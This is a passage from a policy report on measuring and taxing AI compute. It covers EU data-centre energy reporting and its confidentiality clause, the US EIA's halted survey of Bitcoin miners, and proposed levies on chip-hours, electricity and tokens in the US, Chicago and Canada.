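A data centre's electricity use limits how much computing its chips can have done, though it doesn't reveal who is renting them. It is the closest measure of compute use available to outsiders. Power companies already record electricity use for billing, and European Union law has required data centres to report it since 2024. Legislators want the figures mainly because of power bills, water shortages and carbon emissions, but the figures could also help an authority find large AI clusters without asking a provider about any customer.

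### From electricity to operations

At the earlier rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, cooling included, the 69 million chip-hours in the billing example would use about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Someone who knows only the electricity figure can reverse the calculation:

1. Start with the site's electricity use, 97 GWh.
2. Divide by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total energy to the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, the equipment used 88 GWh.
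3. Divide by the power each chip draws without cooling, about 1.27 kilowatts. This gives 69 million chip-hours.
4. Multiply by the useful operations in one chip-hour, 1.44 × 10^18 at the speed in the example. The result is 10^26 operations.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the hardware. Compared with the H100, Nvidia's older A100 performs a little over half as many operations per watt at peak speed, and the newer B200 about 1.6 times as many. Web servers and storage also use electricity without training models, and even idle chips draw some power. The calculation therefore works best as a rough upper limit, assuming the site runs only efficient AI chips.

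An annual total also doesn't show what the chips were used for. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw 28 megawatts and use about 245 GWh in a full year, whether they worked on one training run or on jobs for a thousand small customers. Hourly readings could reveal the steady load of a large training run, but none of the laws and bills below is known to require hourly reports.

An authority could still use annual totals to decide where to look. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that would have triggered a report under the 2024 US proposal, needs about 140 megawatts, or 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. Very few buildings use that much. Planning permits are a poorer guide because they usually state capacity, and some Dutch data centres run well below theirs, according to *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026).

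### What European operators must report

Article 12 of the revised Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU adopted in September 2023, requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. It exempts information that the law protects as a trade secret or confidential. The European Commission then wrote the details in a delegated regulation, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block but not amend.

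*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough to power roughly 400 H100s. Operators had to send their first reports to a European database by 15 September 2024. Since 2025 they have had to report every May on the previous calendar year.

The regulation lists 24 indicators, including a site's total energy consumption, the energy its computing equipment uses, its water intake, the waste heat it passes on for reuse and its renewable energy. Operators report total energy and computing energy separately, so an authority can skip the second step of the calculation above.

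Operators must report the total capacity of their servers, as measured by a standard test called SERT, but this figure misses most AI computing. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told the Commission that SERT does not capture the performance of accelerators, the class of chips that includes the H100. Electricity use is therefore a better guide to AI computing than reported server capacity.

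Colocation operators rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) says that these operators have no access to data on equipment that their customers own and keep confidential. This objection is sound for server capacity but weaker for electricity, which the operator supplies and can measure. The regulation allowed colocation operators to report partial data for the first two years if they could not gather the rest.

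The public sees only national and EU-wide figures from the database, such as total electricity and water use and average PUE.

### How site-level data became confidential

The European Commission's draft regulation of 11 December 2023, *the first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme*, already limited publication to aggregates, but it had no rule for how authorities should handle a request for one site's figures. Residents or journalists could have requested them under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, and the authority would have had to weigh each request.

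Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to rule this out. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, written for the journalists' network Investigate Europe, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found that both had proposed the same new article at the start of 2024. The table shows the text at each of its three stages.

| | Commission draft, December 2023 | DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, January 2024 | Final regulation, March 2024 |
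|---|---|---|---|
| Published from the database | National and EU aggregates | The same | The same |
| Site-level data held by authorities | No confidentiality rule | All confidential, including the ratios calculated from it | All confidential |
| Requests under access laws | Not mentioned | Data counts as commercially confidential | The same, in almost the same words |
| Deletion of site-level data | Not mentioned | Within two years | Not mentioned |

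The final article uses DIGITALEUROPE's proposed wording verbatim, describing the data as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres". The Commission also added a slightly shorter version of DIGITALEUROPE's explanatory paragraph. It corrected the number of the directive, which the association had mistyped as 2023/1719.

The Commission granted only some of the industry's requests. It rejected a proposed rule to delete data after two years, which would have erased the records authorities need to see how a site has grown. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked for ten indicators to be dropped, although two of its members, Danfoss and Siemens, dissented. The Commission dropped two, battery running time and rated cooling capacity, and kept the others, including floor area and data traffic.

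The matching wording leaves little doubt about who drafted the clause, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission would otherwise have left the data open to requests. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an unnamed EU official said the Commission had adopted a text reflecting the comments it received. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a June 2023 draft of a study for the Commission had already recommended against making sites' data traffic public. Some secrecy was therefore likely anyway, but the proposal to extend it from a few sensitive items to every item, including electricity and water, first appears in the companies' submissions.

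AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, which presents research by the organisation and Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that companies then used the clause in national lobbying. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom have urged Germany to treat site-level data as a business secret too, citing harmonisation with EU law.

### Trade secrets and physical security

DIGITALEUROPE gave the Commission two main reasons for keeping data centre indicators secret. First, competitors could work out what hardware a provider uses and what services it sells, especially from all the indicators together. Second, attackers could use figures on electricity and data traffic to identify the most important sites. The association also said it feared requests for the data from competitors and non-governmental organisations.

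The first reason is a weak argument against publishing a single annual electricity figure. The association's example was a count of server racks, which the final regulation does not require. An annual total is also old by the time anyone sees it, since an operator reports the electricity used in a January 2026 training run in May 2027, as part of a figure for the whole year. A rival could learn how large the site was, but not when the run took place or what it was for. The risk grows with the number of indicators published, so publishing only a few would avoid most of it.

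The security argument is stronger for spare power and cooling components than for electricity use. Operators must also report how many of these spares they have, and an authority has good reason to keep that number secret because a saboteur could use it to work out how much equipment to disable. Annual electricity totals do indicate which sites are most important, but they would add little to what an attacker could already find out, because a building that draws 100 megawatts has a substation, rows of cooling equipment and usually a public planning file.

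These arguments justify protecting some of the data, such as the layout of a data centre's backup power, but they do not show that its water intake needs the same protection. The directive already exempted trade secrets.

### The legal case against blanket secrecy

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, said it clearly violates them. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case which information deserves protection.

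Article 5(5) of the delegated regulation orders the Commission and member states to keep operators' information confidential. One argument against it is that a delegated regulation may not contradict the directive it supplements, and the directive requires publication by default, with confidentiality as an exception. Article 5(5) also fits poorly with the regulation's own introduction, which says that operators should "make public" their information. Strictly, the article binds only the authorities, so a member state could still require operators to publish their own figures. EUDCA tells its members that the publication of site-level data depends on how each country applies the directive and the regulation.

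The scholars also rely on the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Under the convention and the EU laws that implement it, an authority may withhold requested information to protect commercial interests, but it must interpret this exception narrowly and weigh those interests against the public interest. Article 5(5) appears to decide the outcome in advance for every site and indicator. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, told Schmidt and Joyner he could not recall a comparable case.

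The rules are stricter still for information on emissions, which authorities generally may not withhold on commercial grounds. It is unclear how much data-centre information counts as information on emissions. In a 2016 case about the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU's Court of Justice held that the category extends beyond measured emissions but does not cover all information with some link to them. The fuel a site burns in its backup generators is directly linked to local emissions, while the link for grid electricity is looser because the emissions occur at a power station. No court appears to have ruled on the clause itself.

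Early in 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep all site-level data confidential. Schmidt told Jahangir that the Commission had received several requests for the data and refused them all. On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to delete the confidentiality clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

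### Who has reported

By the time of the April 2026 investigation, only about 770 eligible data centres (36%) had reported, and nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the submitted data accurate and reliable. Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if it published individual sites' figures.

The low response weakens that argument, because most operators have not reported despite the secrecy. Publication might have lowered the response further, and no comparison exists to settle the question. But reporting is compulsory, and authorities can penalise operators that refuse. For anyone hoping to use the database to find AI clusters, the missing reports matter more than the secrecy, because the Commission and national authorities can already read the site-level data that operators do file.

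### The 2026 label

The Commission responded to demands for more openness by proposing a public label for each data centre. According to the Irish law firm Philip Lee, a draft of 26 March 2026 kept the confidentiality clause but exempted information on the label. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) reports that the draft also dropped the data-traffic indicators, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked two years earlier, and again eased the duties of colocation operators.

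The Commission postponed its sustainability label for data centres in June. *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over nuclear power. The Commission adopted the regulation on 21 September, and Mondaq's *Data Centres* identifies new indicators for nuclear energy as the main change from the draft. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

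Each label will grade a site's PUE and its water usage effectiveness (WUE), the water the site takes in for each unit of energy its computing equipment uses. The PUE scale runs from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9), according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*. Each site's total electricity use will stay secret, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

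A label of this kind gives almost no information about compute, because a 1-megawatt site and a 200-megawatt site can both have a PUE of 1.12 and an A rating. Efficiency ratios leave out size, so residents also can't use them to tell how much a new data centre will strain their grid or water supply.

Outsiders can partly get round the secrecy by estimating a site's energy use from its water use. If a label gives a site's WUE as 0.4 cubic metres per megawatt-hour, and a local water company's records show that the site took in 80,000 cubic metres that year, then its computing equipment used 200,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 18,000 H100s all year. The method works only where the water records are public and complete, and it is unreliable for sites that use very little water.

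The industry still objected to the label. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) sets out the view of CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the American trade association. CCIA Europe said that using the same scale for Finland and southern Spain ignores climate, and that operators could improve their water grade by choosing cooling systems that use more electricity. Both points are technically right, because a cool climate makes a low PUE easier to achieve and evaporative cooling saves electricity by using water. But the label shows the energy and water grades side by side, so a buyer can see the trade-off.

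CCIA Europe also warned that the scheme could push investment out of the EU, but gave no estimate of how much. The label grades data centres without limiting their energy or water use. Binding limits may come later. The Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. Operators' objections to the label may be partly about those standards.

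### How Bitcoin miners stopped a US survey

The first American attempt to collect such data covered a different use of computing, cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that do nothing but compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward, so a miner's electricity use translates into computing more directly than an AI data centre's does. Early in 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. That range was wide, and the EIA decided to ask miners how much electricity they used.

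Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions must first publish its plan and accept comments for 60 days. It then needs approval from the White House budget office, which allows another 30 days for comments. The budget office can grant emergency approval for up to 180 days, without the usual comment periods, if the agency needs the information urgently and the normal procedure would probably cause public harm, or if an unanticipated event has occurred.

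In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked the White House budget office for emergency approval to survey Bitcoin miners. It argued that a rise of about 50% in the price of Bitcoin was encouraging more mining while cold weather was straining the power grid. The budget office agreed within days. In February the EIA told 82 mining companies to answer monthly questions about their sites, machines and electricity use. Companies that refused faced fines.

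The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a large mining company, sued in federal court in Waco on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency, and Riot said the form took far longer to complete than the half-hour the EIA estimated. Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He found that the facts the EIA relied on fell far short of justifying emergency action, and that the miners could not recover their compliance costs or undo the disclosure of confidential information even if they later won.

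The government settled on 1 March. The EIA agreed to:

- end the emergency survey;
- destroy the answers it had already received, and keep them confidential until then;
- publish a new notice of any planned survey and accept comments for 60 days;
- pay the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their litigation costs.

A procedural flaw was enough because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be punished for ignoring a federal survey that lacks proper approval. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether miners' electricity use was a trade secret or whether the EIA could ever ask for it. Congress gave the agency broad powers to collect energy data in the 1970s, and the settlement did not change those powers.

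The lawsuit ended the emergency survey, but the EIA could still have repeated it through the ordinary process, and appears not to have done so. Miners' opposition may have discouraged the agency, as may the change in January 2025 to an administration much friendlier to cryptocurrency.

The miners had a good procedural complaint, because price rises are normal in the Bitcoin market and the EIA could have begun the ordinary process months earlier. But the case gives little support to the broader claim that electricity data are too sensitive to collect.

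### American reporting in late 2026

The EIA's regular statistics still do not separate data centres from other customers. Utilities report their sales by broad class, and a data centre usually counts as commercial, along with shops and offices. In 2026 the agency began regional pilot studies of data centres, including in Texas and northern Virginia.

Several bills in Congress would go further. Senator Warner's S. 5054 has a 25-megawatt threshold. H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June, would require any facility above 50 megawatts that trains or runs AI to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) contrasts H.R. 9183 with a 2024 Senate bill that would have made reporting voluntary. The 50-megawatt threshold is enough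 power for about 36,000 H100s. The 28-megawatt site in the billing example falls below it and would not have to report unless it belonged to a larger connected group.

The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. If operators could claim under this exception that their annual electricity use was confidential, the public might learn little more than it does from the EU's database. The bill's sponsors could prevent this by listing the figures that operators may not withhold.

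Under the bill, the EPA would first ask an operator that reports late to correct the problem, and could impose a penalty only after six months. The penalty would depend on the size of the site and the length of the delay, but the bill does not set an amount.

The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced by Representative Eugene Vindman at the end of October, is much tougher. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that operators would have to tell the EIA who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses and what costs it could pass on to other utility customers. They would also have to disclose any secrecy agreements between owners and public officials. Fines for missing, incomplete or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day. At $2 per chip-hour, a fully rented 50-megawatt site would earn about $1.7 million a day, so few operators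 could treat such a fine as a routine expense.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass before then. Democrats will then control the House, which may help similar bills there, but getting them through the Senate will be harder. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. A Senate vote of 57 to 43 was not enough to overcome Democratic opposition.

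States have acted faster on costs and grid reliability than on disclosure. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to tell the grid operator about their backup generators and any similar connection requests they have elsewhere in the state. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required data centres to report their water use, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before the state understood their effect on businesses and consumers. In September 2026 he signed seven data-centre bills, three of which shift grid costs from households to operators.

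The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main American trade group, has repeatedly said that data centres should pay the full cost of their electricity service. Whether they do is hard for outsiders to check without site-level figures. Utilities have these figures and state regulators can demand them, but households that suspect they are subsidising a data centre usually cannot see them. The coalition has also objected to state rules that single out data centres from other large users of power. This objection has some merit, since a grid has to supply an aluminium smelter just as it does a data centre of the same size. A rule for every customer above 50 megawatts would meet the objection and still cover the largest AI sites.

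## Taxes and levies on cloud use

An authority that knows a data centre's electricity use or sales can tax them, and in 2026 lawmakers in Virginia and Washington moved to do so. Unlike a reporting requirement, a levy lets the provider pass some of the cost to customers by raising prices. It also creates a record of use even when the government only wants the money, because the provider must measure whatever is taxed to work out what it owes.

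### What the provider would count

Suppose a government charges 10 cents for every hour that a customer rents an AI chip. A neocloud that rents out 20,000 chips for 80% of the year sells about 140 million chip-hours and owes $14 million. The chip-hours are already on its invoices. To file a tax return, it would have to:

1. work out which customers the levy covers, for instance those in the taxing country;
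2. subtract any exempt uses, such as university research;
3. add the chip-hours it used itself, if the levy covers them;
4. multiply the total by 10 cents.

The tax return could consist of a single total with no customer names. The provider would still have to keep the invoices, because tax officials might audit them. Each exemption adds to what the provider must find out. For example, an exemption for research would require it to ask customers what they use the chips for.

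A flat charge of $0.10 per chip-hour is a 5% tax on a chip that rents for $2 an hour but a 10% tax on an older chip that rents for $1. A charge per operation would treat the two more evenly, but the provider would have to measure how hard the chips worked, which is close to a monitoring duty. A tax set as a percentage of the rental price avoids both problems, but there is no rental price when the provider uses the chips itself.

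Governments could also tax AI output. Developers usually bill for it in tokens, which are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2% to the price of a model that sells at $25 per million and double the price of one that sells at 50 cents. The AI developer normally holds the token counts, so a cloud provider that only rents chips to the developer would have to get the counts from it.

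### Who bears the cost

The cost of a tax falls mainly on whichever side has fewer alternatives, regardless of which side sends the money to the government. Economists measure this with elasticities, the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small tax, the customers' share is roughly the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities. The table shows this split for a levy of 10 cents on a $2 chip-hour, using invented elasticities.

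| Situation | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Customer pays | Provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres are full and providers cannot add chips | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $1.90 |
| Both sides can adjust equally | 1 | 1 | $2.05 | $1.95 |
| Customers can easily rent from untaxed providers | 1 | 9 | $2.01 | $1.91 |
| Providers have had years to build less, and customers cannot leave | 9 | 1 | $2.09 | $1.99 |

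A provider whose customers can leave absorbs nine cents of the ten-cent levy on each chip-hour, so it has a strong reason to oppose the levy. A provider whose customers can't leave loses only one cent per chip-hour, plus some sales. Much therefore depends on whether the levy applies to chips located in the taxing country or to customers located there. Customers can avoid a levy on chips by renting abroad. Moving servers abroad doesn't avoid a levy on customers, but the government then has to collect it from foreign providers.

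A government could also use part of the proceeds to pay providers for collecting the levy, much as the US government reimbursed telephone carriers for some wiretapping equipment.

### A copyright levy on cloud storage

Under European copyright law, countries may let people copy music and films for private use, provided that the rightholders receive fair compensation. Many countries raise the money through a levy on phones, computers and blank storage media. In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the levy should also apply to online storage. Austro-Mechana, an Austrian society that collects these payments, had demanded money from Strato, a German company that sold cloud storage to customers in Austria.

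Strato refused to pay the copyright levy because it sold no physical storage media, only space on servers in Germany, according to Pinsent Masons. It added that its Austrian users had already paid the levy when they bought the devices they uploaded from, as Morrison Foerster's *Are Cloud Service Providers Subject to Copyright Levies?* explains. The price of its servers had also included a German levy. Vienna's Commercial Court dismissed the claim on the first ground, and the appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

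The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the private-copying exception covers copies stored in the cloud, so rightholders must receive compensation for them, though not necessarily from cloud providers. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that member states may instead charge the producer or importer of the servers. They may also take account of levies on other devices, but if several devices are used in a single act of copying, the combined levy must not exceed the possible harm to rightholders.

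Strato's argument that it sold a service and not a storage medium therefore failed, but Austria could still exempt cloud providers from the levy if the compensation came from elsewhere. Strato's complaint about paying twice was stronger, and the Court's ceiling partly addresses it. The same complaint could arise over compute, since separate taxes might fall on the electricity used in one chip-hour, the data centre's revenue and the tokens produced. However, the ceiling exists because the copyright levy compensates for a specific harm, and an ordinary tax has no such limit.

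Charging the importer of the servers is also better for privacy, because the importer has no information about the people who will use them. The equivalent for compute would be a tax on the sale of AI chips, which would create no record of who rented them.

### Chicago's lease tax

Chicago taxes rented computing directly, under a tax on leased property that also covers cars and office equipment. The city treats a cloud service as a "non-possessory" lease of a computer, in which the customer uses the machine without taking it away. The City of Chicago's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax (7550)* gives the rates up to 2021, and KPMG (2024) and EY (2026) report the two later increases.

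| From January | Rate on rented computing |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.25% |
| 2020 | 7.25% |
| 2021 | 9% |
| 2025 | 11% |
| 2026 | 15% |

Mayor Brandon Johnson had proposed a 14% rate for 2026, according to KPMG (2025). The city council, which wanted a different budget, set the rate at 15%. Johnson neither signed nor vetoed the council's version, CohnReznick reports. The ordinance rules out another increase before 2028.

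*Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson's Cloud Tax*, from the free-market advocacy group Illinois Policy Institute, sets out the main objections. The institute argued that businesses would pass the cost to consumers and that the tax made Chicago less attractive to companies. It does not represent the cloud providers or their customers. The first objection is probably right about services with no good untaxed substitute. The second is harder to judge. The tax depends on use in Chicago, so a company cannot avoid the tax by choosing a server in another state, but it could open its next office in a suburb.

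The institute also reported the city's forecast that the 14% rate would bring in $1.1 billion in 2026, including $333 million from the increase. The rise of three percentage points would by itself account for only about $236 million of the $1.1 billion, but the figures are consistent if the city also expected taxable leases to grow by about 13%. The city therefore did not expect the tax to drive customers away, although demand for cloud services was growing so fast that the forecast could hide some losses. The forecast covers all leased property, not only cloud services.

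In the best-known lawsuit over the tax, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2017 for the car rental companies Hertz and Enterprise. It held that the city could not tax cars rented outside its borders merely because it presumed that Chicago residents would drive them in Chicago. The case matters for cloud services because providers also need some evidence of where customers use what they rent. No court appears to have struck down the tax as it applies to cloud computing.

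If a developer ran the $139 million training job in the billing example from an office in Chicago, it could owe about $21 million in tax. It could avoid the tax by having engineers in another city run the job. A local levy like this suits software that office staff use every day much better than it suits AI training.

### Canada's digital services tax

Companies facing a levy abroad can ask their own government to oppose it. Canada's digital services tax, which became law in June 2024, took 3% of revenue from Canadian users of online marketplaces, targeted advertising and social media, and from the sale of user data. It did not cover rented computing as such. Only groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than C$20 million of covered revenue in Canada had to pay, and many of those were American. Canada's parliamentary budget officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion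 over five years.

American technology associations, including CCIA, urged the US government to act against Canada's digital services tax, and the Biden administration opened a formal trade dispute in August 2024. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

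Earlier that month, the Senate Finance Committee had proposed raising US taxes by up to 15% for countries that imposed unfair taxes on American companies, according to Axios' *Big Tech tax counterpunch makes it in Senate Finance text* (2025). Congress dropped the idea before passing the bill. Industry had criticised the House version as too broad, so businesses would not accept just any form of retaliation.

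The companies' campaign was one of several influences on the outcome. Trump had his own objections to foreign digital taxes. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and relief from American tariffs, which it wanted, was worth far more to it than the tax.

A foreign levy on cloud use could meet similar pressure from the US government, because the three largest cloud providers are all American. Such pressure would not protect them from the domestic levies that members of Congress proposed in 2026.

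### Taxing data centres in the United States

The most developed federal plan is Senator Ron Wyden's. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) calls for a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States. The tax would exclude most corporate IT departments and small local operators. For all but the largest companies, it would be reduced by the share of equipment installed before 2024. A site with $1 million of older equipment and $4 million of newer equipment would pay 20% less.

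A company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre has no receipts to tax, so the staff proposed estimating them from costs. Suppose such a site costs $300 million a year in equipment, electricity, rent and wages, and the rules add 20% for profit. Its deemed receipts would be $360 million, and a 3% tax would be $10.8 million. The method would apply to the biggest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to any site where more than half the services go to a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centres.

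These rules would give the tax authority information that no current US law requires cloud providers to report, including how much a company like Google spends on its own computing. But an operator cannot always tell whether its main customer has spent more than $2 billion, since much of that spending may go to competitors, so the customer would have to disclose it. Officials concerned with AI safety could not simply consult the returns, because federal law keeps tax information confidential, with limited exceptions.

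Senator Ron Wyden published draft tax legislation on 23 October and wants the revenue to help workers whom AI displaces, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The draft doesn't specify the rates, but it would tax data centres that the largest cloud companies use at a higher rate than others, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a tax of 10% of gross revenue.

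Representative Andrea Salinas would tax electricity instead. Her bill would charge data centres above 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An operator would need only its electricity meter to calculate the tax. For an H100, the tax would add about 1.4 cents to the cost of a chip-hour, or 0.7% of a $2 price.

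Virginia has gone further than Congress. Its 2026 budget deal included a two-year tax on data center electricity of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, capped at $600 million a year, according to Particle News' *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*. The Data Center Coalition warned that the tax could deter investment and jobs. Yet the deal also kept sales-tax exemptions worth nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times the new tax's annual cap. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes this as a possible model for other states, which could keep the incentive to build data centers while charging for the burdens of operating them. The tax would still give operators some reason to choose a state with the same exemption but no electricity tax.

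### Taxing tokens

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026, would tax AI output. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models would pay the greater of 2% of the market value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The money would fund public jobs.

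The two calculations cover different business models. A company that processes tokens worth $100 million but gives half of them away earns $50 million. It would owe $1.5 million based on its revenue or $2 million based on its tokens, and would pay the larger amount. Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage because they bill for it. That is true of paid use, but someone would have to estimate a market price for the tokens given away.

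A company that runs a freely available model itself would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Counting tokens or chip-hours can't show whether the company used the model for that purpose, so the tax authority would need to examine its staffing decisions.

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. It would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. The exemption would be easy to administer but would encourage heavy users to switch to exempt models.

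*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, proposes a percentage tax on tokens, charged at the point of sale and payable where the customer is. Cloud providers would have the most to do under this plan. The provider running a developer's model would check the token count in up to three stages and report the tax due. It would first try to verify the count without access to the model's internals. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model had generated its output.

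They concede that the first two stages are still research problems, so a tax introduced now would need the intrusive third stage. Even the first would require cloud providers to collect token-level data that they don't normally have, so the tax would also impose a monitoring duty. Much of this seems avoidable if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill. Officials can then audit the bills, as they do for sales tax, and the number of tokens matters only when the bill is false or nobody was charged.

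Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because a more efficient model might produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing. That would halve the revenue from a tax on operations, even though the tokens replaced just as much human work. But Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax, and its revenue would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass on the savings. Only a fixed charge per token would still raise the same amount, and developers can reduce the number of tokens. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that a provider can redefine the unit. If it split text into longer fragments, so that 1,000 tokens became 800, it would pay a fifth less for the same text.

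### What economists dispute

Supporters mostly want the revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI taxes could pay for retraining or help communities with higher utility bills, if the law reserves the money for them. Irwin and colleagues add that governments rely heavily on taxing wages and would need a substitute if AI did much of the work. Both arguments depend on how much harm AI causes, but under Casar's sliding rates, the tax would rise only if unemployment rose.

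Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax cannot both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because each goal defeats the other. Revenue from a tax on training would also fall as training became more efficient. They favour broader changes to how capital is taxed. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford likewise suggests correcting the imbalance between taxes on workers and on machines, according to PYMNTS.

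Many economists also oppose taxing what businesses buy to make other things, because the tax accumulates at each stage of production and distorts how firms produce. Irwin and colleagues would therefore tax only final consumers. This answers the objection but undermines one of their own reasons for the tax, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. As a business user, a company that replaces its call centre with AI would be exempt.

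A tax on gross receipts raises a further problem because it ignores costs. Michel (2026) argues in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Per Cent*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the total tax could exceed a data centre's profit. This is possible where margins are thin. If providers cannot raise prices, a 3% levy takes 10% of profit at a 30% margin, but 150% at a 2% margin. The levy could therefore hurt a new neocloud more than AWS.

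*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) warns that a compute tax would slow productivity and drive investment abroad. Ostertag's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives funding from large technology companies. The risk to investment depends on the rate. On a $2 chip-hour, a 3% levy costs as much as an electricity price rise of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a 10% levy as much as a rise of 14 cents. A 3% levy could affect where companies build, and a 10% levy almost certainly would. Wyden's staff left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. Taxing those data centres too would remove much of the incentive to move abroad.

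### What providers and AI developers have said

No individual cloud provider appears to have publicly opposed a specific levy on compute or AI output by the end of November 2026. The closest example is the warning about Virginia's electricity tax from the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That warning doesn't show what any one of them thinks of a federal tax. Companies may have sent comments to Wyden's staff in August without publishing them.

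Some AI executives have spoken in favour of taxing AI use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, calling it a reasonable solution even though it was against his economic interest (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they backed the proposed taxes.

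Cloud providers may soon have to take a position on such taxes. Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee from January 2027, but Democrats will still need a few Republican votes to pass most bills. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) predicts that Congress will start with existing tax breaks, since Republican senators have also proposed cutting some of them. Ending the immediate write-off of AI data-centre investment would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years and make computing more expensive, without requiring providers to count chip-hours.

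## Banks and the duty to report customers

No duty to report compute use has been in force long enough to show how cloud providers respond to it, but American banks have had comparable duties since the early 1970s. They sued to stop the duties, neglected them, and eventually sent the government more reports than investigators could use.

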